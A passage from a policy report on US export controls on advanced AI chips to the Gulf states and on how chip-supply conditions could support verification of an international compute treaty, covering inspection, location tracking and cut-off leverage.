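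Gulf buyers never had to comply, because BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were to start, that it would not enforce them. The text was not repealed for another eighteen months. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought the practical effect small, because the auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything, but the decision added to the confusion among exporters. The confusion mattered less for the Gulf than for Singapore or Malaysia, because BIS kept enforcing the older licence requirement for countries in Group D:4.

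### Investment as the price of access

President Trump replaced the general scheme with bilateral deals. In the framework he and the Emirati president announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to guard against diversion. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres.

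Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for 1 GW. At that price, the matching requirement would oblige the Emirates to invest about $150 billion in American data centres if the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi were built. Washington seems to have treated the obligation as a real condition. American newspapers reported in autumn 2025 that Lutnick was holding back licences until the Emirati investments became firmer, and the first large approvals came only in the following months.

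Saudi Arabia has no published matching requirement. It pledged in May 2025 to invest $600 billion in the American economy, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the figure to almost $1 trillion when he visited Washington in November. During that visit the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which the White House said would give the kingdom American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, had already promised that the company would not buy Huawei equipment. These promises concern who else may supply or use the data centres, and none of the public terms limits what models a Saudi data centre may train.

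The Commerce Department's approvals for G42 and Humain, for up to 35,000 chips each, followed the visit. The department called their security and reporting requirements rigorous but did not publish them. It counted the chips in units of Nvidia's GB300, the newer type of Blackwell, which has a TPP of about 54,000, so each approval was worth:

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

Under the Diffusion Rule, that many chips would have exceeded the national ceiling for either country, even if that ceiling had been doubled. G42 or Humain could have bought them only by qualifying under the published security standards. The two companies may have accepted equally strict terms in November 2025, but only the buyer and the Commerce Department have seen the licence conditions, so outsiders cannot check them and a treaty body could not rely on them.

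### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 Bloomberg and Reuters described a draft rule that would have restored general conditions and scaled them to the size of the purchase. Orders of up to about 1,000 GB300 chips would have received a light review. A company building a larger cluster would have needed clearance before applying for licences, and might have had to disclose its business model and allow American officials on site. If one company held more than 200,000 chips in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and match the purchase with investment in American AI.

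The November 2025 approvals would have fallen into the middle tier, where site visits were possible. Stargate UAE would have reached the top tier at less than half of its planned 1 GW, since 200,000 chips need about 460 MW at 2.3 kilowatts per chip.

The draft came closer to a verification scheme than anything Washington has adopted. It would have based a buyer's obligations on how much computing it had, with officials visiting the larger sites and a government taking responsibility for the largest. The Commerce Department never issued it. Holland & Knight found in early June that the Diffusion Rule still had no replacement, and the rules that followed in July and November had no size tiers. The July rule gave one country better treatment. The threshold in the November rule depends on how much computing a data centre sells to Chinese customers, so a site of any size can stay below it.

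### Licence-free chips for approved names in the UAE

BIS published the UAE rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register), on 10 July 2026, with immediate effect. The rule took the UAE out of two groups of countries of concern, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4, and added it to A:5, the group of America's closest trading partners. In the preamble, BIS cites the UAE's export controls, its investments in the United States and its part in the American campaign against Iran.

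The move would have freed every Emirati buyer from the chip licence requirement, because BIS was enforcing that requirement only in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS therefore kept the requirement for the UAE through a special provision and exempted the recipients on a three-part approved list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the regulations. A seller can ship without a licence only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list.

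UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, are the first group that qualifies. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify just because of their ties to the government.

The second part lists G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud, and Core42, G42's cloud and AI services company. Their approval covers only advanced chips. Agencies and the American firms may also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for a wide range of military and dual-use goods.

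The last part names eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their subsidiaries are covered too.

G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval. BIS says in the preamble that the two will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. The note under the table of names ends both approvals automatically on that date, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a notice. The note does not mention nationality. BIS could therefore extend the approval of a company that stayed Emirati, and it would have to issue a notice before the deadline to keep a company that had become American on the list.

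BIS does not define "U.S. companies". Elsewhere in the chip rules, it looks at where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. By that test, registering G42 in Delaware would probably not make it a U.S. company while Sheikh Tahnoun controlled it from Abu Dhabi. If G42 became American in substance, Washington could regulate it as it regulates Microsoft, wherever its data centres were. International inspectors would still need Emirati consent to enter a building in Abu Dhabi.

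Any other company can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary considers the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", consults the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and decides within 30 days. Ordinary licence applications can also go to the Defense and Energy Departments. BIS separately promised to look favourably on licences involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs.

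The published rule requires no security standard, regular report or site visit for licence-free chips. The 2025 framework may contain such terms, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The operator applying for validated status in 2024 had to open its site and name its customers, but in 2026 an operator only needs to be on the list. This means chips can go straight to military users, who would be the most likely to refuse an inspector later.

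### The interim rule of November 2026

A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 repealed the Diffusion Rule and, with it, the validated status for data centres. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the new rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement with one that covers buyers in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as before 2025, and buyers in the UAE who are not on the approved-entity list. BIS will presume approval of applications for D:1, D:4 and the UAE. It will presume denial for China, Macau and the other countries in D:5, except for some less powerful chips for China and Macau.

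The firm does not mention Saudi Arabia, but both Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in D:4 before 2026, and the July rule moved only the UAE. For Saudi Arabia and Qatar, the November rule mostly confirms BIS's existing practice.

| Recipient | Licence for advanced chips | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | No end date |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | Approval ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
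| Eight listed American companies in the UAE | Not needed | No end date |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Needed | BIS presumes approval |
| Buyers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, including American companies | Needed | BIS presumes approval |

The last row may look odd because BIS exempted American companies in the five countries it added to the licence list in November (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), but that exemption does not cover Group D:4. Microsoft can therefore import chips into Abu Dhabi freely but needs a licence to install the same chips in Riyadh.

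Everyone in the table is also subject to a second control, the licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives the equivalent in newer hardware as 223 GB300-generation chips, or four of Nvidia's standard racks.

Of the 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42, 223 could serve Chinese customers without a licence. These are about 0.6% of the total and draw half a megawatt. On the assumptions used earlier, they would need about 14 years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS set its threshold far below the level at which a treaty on training large models would need to intervene.

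Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that entities on the approved list are still subject to this control, and WilmerHale found no exception for data centres that American companies operate. BIS reviews these applications case by case, without a presumption either way. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only exemption is for systems that do nothing but rank or recommend products and content, like those used by online shops and social networks. It does not cover systems that generate text, images or software.

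BIS makes the chip seller responsible for checking the data centre's customers. The seller must obtain the data centre's records on them, including who owns or controls them, and be able to show those records to BIS. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve this before shipping. Dividing the work among buildings does not avoid these checks, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

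Computing power sold to intermediaries also counts. The preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), describes a customer with no Chinese ownership that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Gulf data centre may therefore have to find out, for the first time, what its customers train and for whom.

BIS also claims that part of this was already law. In its view, a 2023 rule always required a licence where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, even remotely, and companies that understood the rule otherwise should report themselves. The claim is open to dispute, because BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote use, and Congress has not passed it.

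In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. The UAE, which gained a higher standing only in July, has the most to lose. The threat gives Washington a way to hold a government responsible for what companies on its territory do, and a treaty condition would need one too.

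BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the AI talks with China, therefore now has a role in setting the conditions on chips.

### Which conditions could carry a treaty duty

The conditions fall into four kinds. Anti-diversion conditions keep chips and computing power away from China. Security conditions protect the hardware and the models from theft. Investment conditions bring money to the United States, and AI-use conditions restrict what anyone may do with the chips.

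| Measure | Anti-diversion | Security | Investment | Limits on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre authorisation, 2024 | Customer lists, reports | Site reviews, host-government assurances | None | None specific to AI models |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | National ceilings | Standards for large buyers | None for Gulf buyers | Licence to export weights of the largest closed models |
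| UAE framework, May 2025 | Alignment of export controls | Mostly unpublished | Matching data centres in the United States | None published |
| Saudi commitments, 2025 | Promise not to buy from Huawei | Protection from foreign influence | Broad pledge of up to $1 trillion | None published |
| Licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Reporting | Unpublished requirements | None in the published terms | None published |
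| Draft of March 2026 (never issued) | Clearance before licensing | Site visits, government assurances | Matching investment for the largest buyers | None reported |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved names only | None published | None in the rule | None |
| Interim rule, November 2026 | Checks on customers and their owners | None | None | Services to Chinese companies, with an exemption for recommender systems |

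The demand that G42 and Core42 become American is hard to classify because it reduces the risk of diversion by bringing the companies under American law, and would probably also bring business to the United States.

Anti-diversion conditions could include the simplest treaty duty, declaring how many chips a country has and where they are. For Saudi Arabia, exporters' records must already support licence applications. For the five countries added in November, BIS also requires monthly reports on shipments to American companies. According to The National Law Review, these reports list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A treaty register would need nearly the same entries. BIS does not require these reports for licence-free shipments to G42, so extending the requirement to the UAE would be a small and obvious first step.

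The information goes to Washington, which makes it hard to use in an agreement with China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Such an agreement would require regular release to a body that would probably include China. American records also don't cover Huawei chips in the same country, so on their own they could support only facility-specific inspection.

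The rule about missing information might be more useful in a treaty than the records themselves. Since November, a data centre can lose its chip supply if its operator will not answer questions about its customers' nationality, and BIS does not have to prove that it did anything wrong. The rule covers only nationality, but if a treaty applied it to an inspector's questions, a supplier could stop shipments without first having to prove a violation.

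Some security conditions bring outsiders into the building. A buyer that has let American officials check its locks and networks will find it harder to argue that any inspection is intolerable. But these conditions exist largely to minimize Chinese access to chips and models. China would probably insist on having its own nationals among a treaty's inspectors, as other members do at the IAEA, and their visits would conflict with the terms under which the buyer got its chips. Either Washington would have to rewrite those terms or the inspectors would need methods that reveal very little about the site.

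Investment conditions cannot serve as verification, because an Emirati fund's payment for a data centre in Texas shows nothing about what happens in Abu Dhabi. The matching requirement does place part of the Emirati investment in the United States, where a treaty that bound the country would cover it anyway. The requirement also gives Washington a financial reason to keep supplying chips, which could affect whether suppliers would enforce a condition.

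Limits on AI use come closest to the purpose of a compute agreement, but Washington has relied on them least. The Diffusion Rule set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its control on model weights, but that control governed the export of finished models and left a Gulf company free to train its own. The November rule's restrictions depend on whom a model is for, though its exemption for recommender systems depends on what the software does. Exporters must report each use of the exemption to BIS, but the published summaries describe no technical check on those reports. A treaty duty would have to cover every large customer, not only the Chinese ones.

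WilmerHale's doubts about the November rule affect such a duty. BIS can attach conditions to the licence for a shipment, but its power to regulate computing services is contested. A duty that the buyer accepts in writing before delivery would be legally stronger than one BIS announced afterwards.

Saudi Arabia needs a licence for each purchase, so BIS could propose a new condition whenever Humain ordered more chips, although refusing a licence over it would depart from the presumption of approval. In the UAE, the agencies and the eight American companies no longer apply for licences, so BIS would have to amend the list before it could ask them to accept inspection. The next opportunity to add a condition for G42 and Core42 is 6 April 2027, when BIS must decide whether to extend their approval and on what terms.

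## How a verification condition on chips would work

No government or company has drafted a treaty-verification condition for chip sales to the Gulf, but most of the parts for one exist in broader proposals and in checks that suppliers make for other reasons. Before delivery, the buyer would promise a treaty body access to its data centres, and the supplier's government would withhold goods if the buyer refused or later broke the promise. The condition's effectiveness would depend on which of the buyer's computers it covers and what the buyer would lose by breaking the promise.

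### Proposals that tie chips to inspection

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, proposes that member states regulate their own most advanced AI to a common safety standard and share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing so that non-members could not undercut them. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier AI hardware and software. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they control most of the supply chain. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If so, the Gulf monarchies could not qualify, and the condition would amount to an embargo.

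Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a new international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. A country would earn its certificate by regulating civilian AI to an agreed minimum standard. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified places, and could refuse to export chips to them. To address the Tarapur problem, in which another supplier takes over the sale, Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to enforce these trade limits to keep its own certificate. A supplier that went on selling to an uncertified buyer would then risk facing the same limits itself.

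The closest model for a full-scope compute condition is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty text, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligent AI if nobody supervised them. Sales between parties would be presumptively approved, and sales to non-parties presumptively denied. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building, whoever made its chips. For comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on serving Chinese customers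 starts at about 758 H100s.

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and restricts research. The draft concedes that governments lack the will to adopt it. Its inspection procedures do not depend on those limits, so governments could use them to enforce a higher cap.

Policy papers on the Gulf have had a different purpose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that the United States continue building data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that keep the two countries from overtaking the American lead in computing. CSET hoped that the Gulf deals could become prototypes for later partnerships if Washington formalised their oversight. Such safeguards apply only to the buyer, whereas an AI compute agreement would also have to cover American data centres.

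### Checking where the chips are

The least controversial treaty duty would be to show that chips are where their owner says they are, and suppliers have moved towards demanding this for export control. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Core42 and Humain seem to fit this description. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company set this condition of supply to satisfy American export officers, without waiting for a law.

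TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a small program on each server that collects operating data, which it cannot alter, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the system also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system uses the delay in communications to track location.

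Delay works as evidence because light in an optical fibre covers only about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a chip a request and receives a signed reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal has made a round trip of at most 400 km, so the chip is no more than 200 km away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by slowing the reply but cannot make it seem closer, unless the secret key that signs the reply has leaked out of the chip. Networks also add delays of their own, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate that the accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shenzhen but not to tell apart two halls in the same city, which inspectors would need to do if the Emirati campus became a network of scattered sites.

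The US Congress may soon make some such check compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including location signals from the chip and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an operator could move chips before the auditors came. The objection is sound, but the department could require unannounced audits in its regulations.

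The bill is not yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which they have done every year for decades. The committee's text applies to covered chips in any foreign country and does not mention licences. If that wording survives, the requirement would cover chips sent to the UAE, including the shipments to G42 that need no licence.

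The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later supports his account, at least for software on recent chips. The company has not given a start date or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

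| Arrangement | What the buyer must accept | What the buyer risks by refusing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (proposal) | National regulation of frontier AI to a common standard | Frontier chips, cloud computing and software | International experts and other members |
| Jurisdictional certification (proposal) | A national regulator that meets minimum standards for civilian AI | Exports of AI products and, if members choose, chip imports | An international body, which reviews the country |
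| MIRI's draft treaty (proposal) | Continuous monitoring of all clusters above 16 H100s | Any right to own AI chips | A technical body, with the United States and China |
| Chip Security Act (bill) | A location or inventory mechanism | Advanced chips under American control | The US Commerce Department |
| Nvidia's requirement (announced) | Fleet Intelligence software and site visits | Nvidia chips, presumably | Nvidia, with audits by BIS |

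A treaty body could not adopt Nvidia's system as it is. The data go to Nvidia, which profits from the sales it would be checking, and China would be unlikely to accept its word about American chips in an American ally's data centre. The software cannot monitor Huawei chips, and a location check does not reveal what the chips are computing.

### What the buyer would sign

If the United States and China concluded a compute agreement and wanted it to cover the Gulf states, they could put the supply condition in the treaty itself, as the NPT does in Article III.2. Every party with a chip industry would then have to apply it. Supplier governments could also agree on the condition among themselves, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did. The quickest way would be for the United States to write it into its own export rules, which already cover nearly every advanced chip that TSMC makes. But China would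 then have no obligation to hold Huawei to the same terms, which is the main reason to put the condition in the treaty.

The buyer's government and the company that owns the data centre would probably both have to sign. The Emirati or Saudi government would sign an agreement with the treaty body, because only a government can admit foreign inspectors and give them legal protection. Nuclear suppliers require such an agreement to be in force before they ship, and the same rule for chips would prevent a government from receiving them without ratifying the agreement. The company would accept matching duties in its purchase contract or licence, which would give the supplier a claim against it without relying on BIS's disputed power over computing services.

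The condition could take much of its content from Scher and colleagues, who specify the duties in detail. Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and describing the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the inspectors had certified their destruction. Otherwise, an operator could write off working chips as faulty and install them elsewhere.

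A sale also differs from a treaty because a buyer that later withdraws still has the goods. The agreement would therefore have to say that inspection continues for as long as the chips exist, even if the buyer leaves the treaty. Chips would be easier to return than a reactor, but a duty to return them, as in the nuclear guidelines, would be no easier to enforce.

The condition should cover new chips, the replacement parts that large clusters steadily need, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. It would also have to cover rented computing, because a country that refused inspection at home could otherwise rent what it needed in a neighbouring state. The MIRI draft allows such rental if the chips are in a party's territory and under monitoring, since inspectors can then watch them whoever the customer is. A stricter version would refuse rental to customers from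 non-parties, which would make the threat of exclusion more serious.

Military computing is the hardest exemption to decide. Trager and colleagues exclude it because they expect civilian rules to be easier to agree on. But the UAE's armed forces can now buy American chips without a licence, and a government could hide a training run by moving it into a military hall. The MIRI draft includes sensitive sites but lets them have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This looks like the better compromise for the Gulf, provided that inspectors can at least check the number of chips.

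### One buyer with two suppliers

An invented example shows why the scope of the condition matters. A Gulf state has an Nvidia site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s and a Huawei site equal to 25,000. A treaty it has not joined forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and American suppliers ask it to accept verification before they deliver more chips.

Under a condition on supplied chips only, inspectors would visit the Nvidia site and have no access to the Huawei site. They would see 80% of the country's computing. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and the calculation earlier assumed that a large run achieves 40% of the peak. The Huawei site would then deliver:

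25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second

At this speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 116 days. Huawei's chips may achieve less than 40% in practice, which would lengthen the run but not prevent it. The site could exceed MIRI's lower limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours.

The inspected site would also help the uninspected one. The government could move all its ordinary work, such as answering users' requests, to the Nvidia chips and leave the Huawei chips free for training, just as imported reactor fuel could free domestic uranium. It could also carry models and training data produced at the Nvidia site to the Huawei site on a few disks. A rule like Britain's "contamination" scheme would extend inspection to any site that used a model from an inspected one, but inspectors cannot track copies of a file as they track fuel rods.

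Under a full-scope compute condition, the country would have to open both sites to inspection or lose access to new Nvidia chips. Keeping one fifth of its computing closed would risk the chip supply for the other four fifths. Most governments would not think that worthwhile unless the closed site mattered for their security.

Inspectors would still have to check whether a third site existed. Huawei's sales records would help if China were a party. Otherwise, inspectors would depend on satellite images, electricity data, intelligence and informants. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, that it is unclear whether they could find those with 1,000, and that the search may become quite difficult below 100. By that estimate, a single Huawei hall would not stay secret for long. The same chips might stay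 hidden if they were split among 25 smaller halls, although running one large training job across them would be slower and would need fast links that inspectors could look for.

Scher and colleagues reject an easier rule that would cover only chips delivered after the condition took effect. The argument for that rule is that new chips soon outnumber old ones, but the danger of a hidden cluster depends on its absolute size, which does not shrink as the world total grows. Like the nuclear suppliers' exemption for existing contracts, the rule would also give buyers a reason to order as many chips as possible before it began.

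### Inspecting use without exposing secrets

Counting chips reveals little that an operator needs to hide, but checking what the chips do is more intrusive. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that a trade-off of this kind explains most failures to limit weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, without revealing so much that a rival could use the information to threaten it. Often no arrangement does both, so the states keep arming even though they would all prefer a deal.

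In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe identify two features of a technology that make this conflict worse. The first is that its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, so inspectors must look more closely. The second is that it is built deeply into the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors who look closely will see many things unrelated to the treaty. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology has both features. AI computing comes close to this, since the same chips train models, run chatbots and analyse military images. Nuclear power is an easier case, because a plant's fuel is separate from most other activity and inspectors can weigh it.

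In the Gulf, more than one party has secrets to protect. The models at Stargate UAE will belong largely to OpenAI and other American tenants, so Washington, which would be imposing the condition, also has reason to keep Chinese inspectors away from the servers. The Emirati government worries about attack. Iran has already named the campus as a target, and a register of each hall's location would help it plan a strike. Scher and colleagues want parties to gather their chips at a small number of sites that inspectors can reach within, for example, 12 hours of an international airport. Emirati officials are considering the opposite, which is to scatter the halls and bury them.

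Some verification methods reveal less than others. The MIRI draft lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms inside the chips. Operators would also declare their workloads, and the technical body would arrange to rerun some of them to check that the results match. Rerunning is the most convincing check and the most intrusive, since it requires the model and the data, though it could be done on a sealed computer that never leaves the building. Under the draft, operators must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and confirming that a chip is off reveals almost nothing.

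Limits on the connections between chips might be the most practical compromise for a Gulf site. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can answer a user's question alone. The technical body could therefore require slow links between groups of chips and have inspectors check the cabling instead of the customers' data. Operators could still sell AI services, which is what most of them want the site for. Slow links would not block all training, because newer training methods spend much of their computing on generating answers, which small groups can do.

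Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators deal with the companies while an international organisation judges whether the regulators do their work, without sending in inspectors of its own. This protects commercial secrets, though they say the organisation would need to take special care to stop governments from using it to obtain other countries' technology. The scheme would be weak in Abu Dhabi, where a regulator would have to be willing to report Sheikh Tahnoun's own company.

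O'Keefe calls the proposed hardware methods "(somewhat) secrecy-preserving" and says that nobody knows how well they would resist a determined state. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that a capable government could not easily defeat in secret, and they had seen little progress since the estimate appeared. An agreement before about 2030 would probably have to rely on people, cameras and cables instead.

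AI inspectors also have to be present at the right time. The IAEA can swab a wall and find traces of enriched uranium years after the work stopped, but a finished training run leaves little more than a model file and electricity bills. Occasional visits would therefore be enough to count chips, but checking how they are used would require continuous monitoring or reliable records.

### Who decides, and what the supplier withholds

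A verification condition needs someone to decide whether a buyer has broken its promise. In the MIRI draft, a technical body monitors compliance under an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions, so each could protect a friendly buyer. The draft also requires the technical body's approval for every chip transfer. Read literally, this would let China block an American sale to Abu Dhabi, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

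The effect of a deadlock in the council depends on whether shipments continue or stop by default. If they continue until the council finds a violation, a veto lets them continue. If they require a current certificate of compliance, a deadlock stops them once the certificate lapses, so the buyer has a reason to satisfy the inspectors quickly. BIS's November rule on unanswered questions about customers is a mild form of the certificate approach. A treaty could stop shipments automatically after missed inspections or late registers, with a short grace period, and leave the council to decide the more serious question of whether someone has carried out a forbidden training run.

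A threat to cut off all supply after any breach would be hard to believe, since no supplier would abandon a billion-dollar customer over a late form. Pausing deliveries costs both sides less, so suppliers could do it more often.

How fast a penalty takes effect depends on what the supplier withholds. A provider can cut off rented computing the same day. Withholding replacement parts takes effect gradually, as components fail, and a careful buyer will have stored some. Without software support, a cluster becomes less efficient over months or years but does not stop. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner can also refuse a firmware update designed to add new controls. New chips are the most valuable item, but the buyer notices their absence only after a delay.

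The import ban in Trager and colleagues' proposal works differently, by reducing the income from chips in a country. Gulf companies are building far more computing than their own populations will use, so they need customers abroad. If other countries refused AI services from uncertified places, a data centre there would lose part of its income at once, even if its chips still worked.

### What remains after a cut-off

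The strength of the threat can be estimated for the invented buyer's Nvidia site. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- On one day all suppliers stop selling the country AI chips, parts and support, and no one replaces them.
- The site's 100,000 H100-equivalents arrived over the previous four years, and each year's purchases added twice as much computing power as those of the year before. The last year's purchases therefore make up 53% of the total.
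- A chip is competitive for four years. After that, newer chips do the same work so much more cheaply that a commercial operator would replace it.
- Every year 5% of the chips that still work fail for good.
- With continued supply, purchases would have gone on doubling.

All of these figures are assumptions. Scher and colleagues say only that AI chips typically last a few years, and the doubling is a guess at how a Gulf build-out might go.

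| Years after the cut-off | Competitive share of the installed chips | Competitive share if purchases had been equal each year | Competitive computing compared with continued supply | Chips still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 93% | 75% | 47% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 53% | 25% | 7% | 86% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

For two years the buyer loses little of its existing computing, because most of its chips are recent, but it falls behind its rivals much faster. After one year it has less than half the competitive computing it would otherwise have had, and after two years it has a fifth. The competitive shares in the table leave out failures, which would lower them slightly. A government that wants to be a world centre of AI would feel the penalty almost immediately, while one that only wants to keep existing services running could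 wait.

The results depend heavily on the assumed lifetime. If chips stay competitive for six years, the installed base loses nothing in the first two years and retains 80% after four. A longer life is plausible in the Gulf because electricity is cheap there, and the main reason to retire a working chip is the power it uses.

The last column matters most for the treaty. At the cut-off, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Four years later, with 81% of the chips working and no new ones, it would need about 36 days. The cut-off would have ruined the site as a business but hardly reduced its ability to do what the treaty forbids.

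Better methods would even increase that ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, which makes a factor of 3⁴ = 81 over four years. The remaining 81% of the chips could then produce, in the same time, a model that would have taken about 66 times as much computing as the full site could supply at the start. This assumes that the trend continues and that the new methods reach the buyer, for example through published research. Such progress is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips.

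A reactor behaves in almost the opposite way. Most power reactors replace about a third of their fuel every one to two years, so without a reserve they would have to shut down within about two years of a cut-off. They would produce as much electricity as before until they shut down, and none afterwards. A government can prepare by storing several years' fuel, which keeps well, whereas stored chips become outdated. Plutonium in used fuel is closer to installed chips, because it remains in the country after supplies stop and the owner can use it without the supplier's help.

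Chips are the largest expense in an AI data centre, and the buyer has to replace nearly all of them every few years, whereas fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. A chip supplier therefore has more commercial influence than a fuel supplier over a buyer that wants to stay competitive. It has very little influence over a buyer that has decided to use its chips for a forbidden training run, which inspectors would have about a month to notice.

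Suppliers could make chips need regular renewal, as fuel does, by building in a permit that expires. A chip would stop working unless it received a new cryptographic code every few months, and the treaty body could withhold the code. The MIRI draft allows for remote deactivation of this kind. With such a permit, a cut-off would take effect within months, but the buyer would have to run its hospitals and ministries on machines that a foreign body could turn off. The mechanism would also be an attractive target for hackers. Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches in its chips in 2025.

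Delivering chips in instalments requires no new technology. The 35,000 chips that Washington authorised for G42 need about 8% of the 1 GW planned for Stargate UAE. While most of a site is empty, a pause in deliveries denies the buyer nearly all of its planned computing capacity, and the few chips already installed cannot do much harm. If suppliers shipped a year's worth of chips at a time, each batch after a clean inspection, they would keep most of that leverage during construction. Once the site is full, they could withhold only the next replacement chips.

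## What Huawei could supply instead

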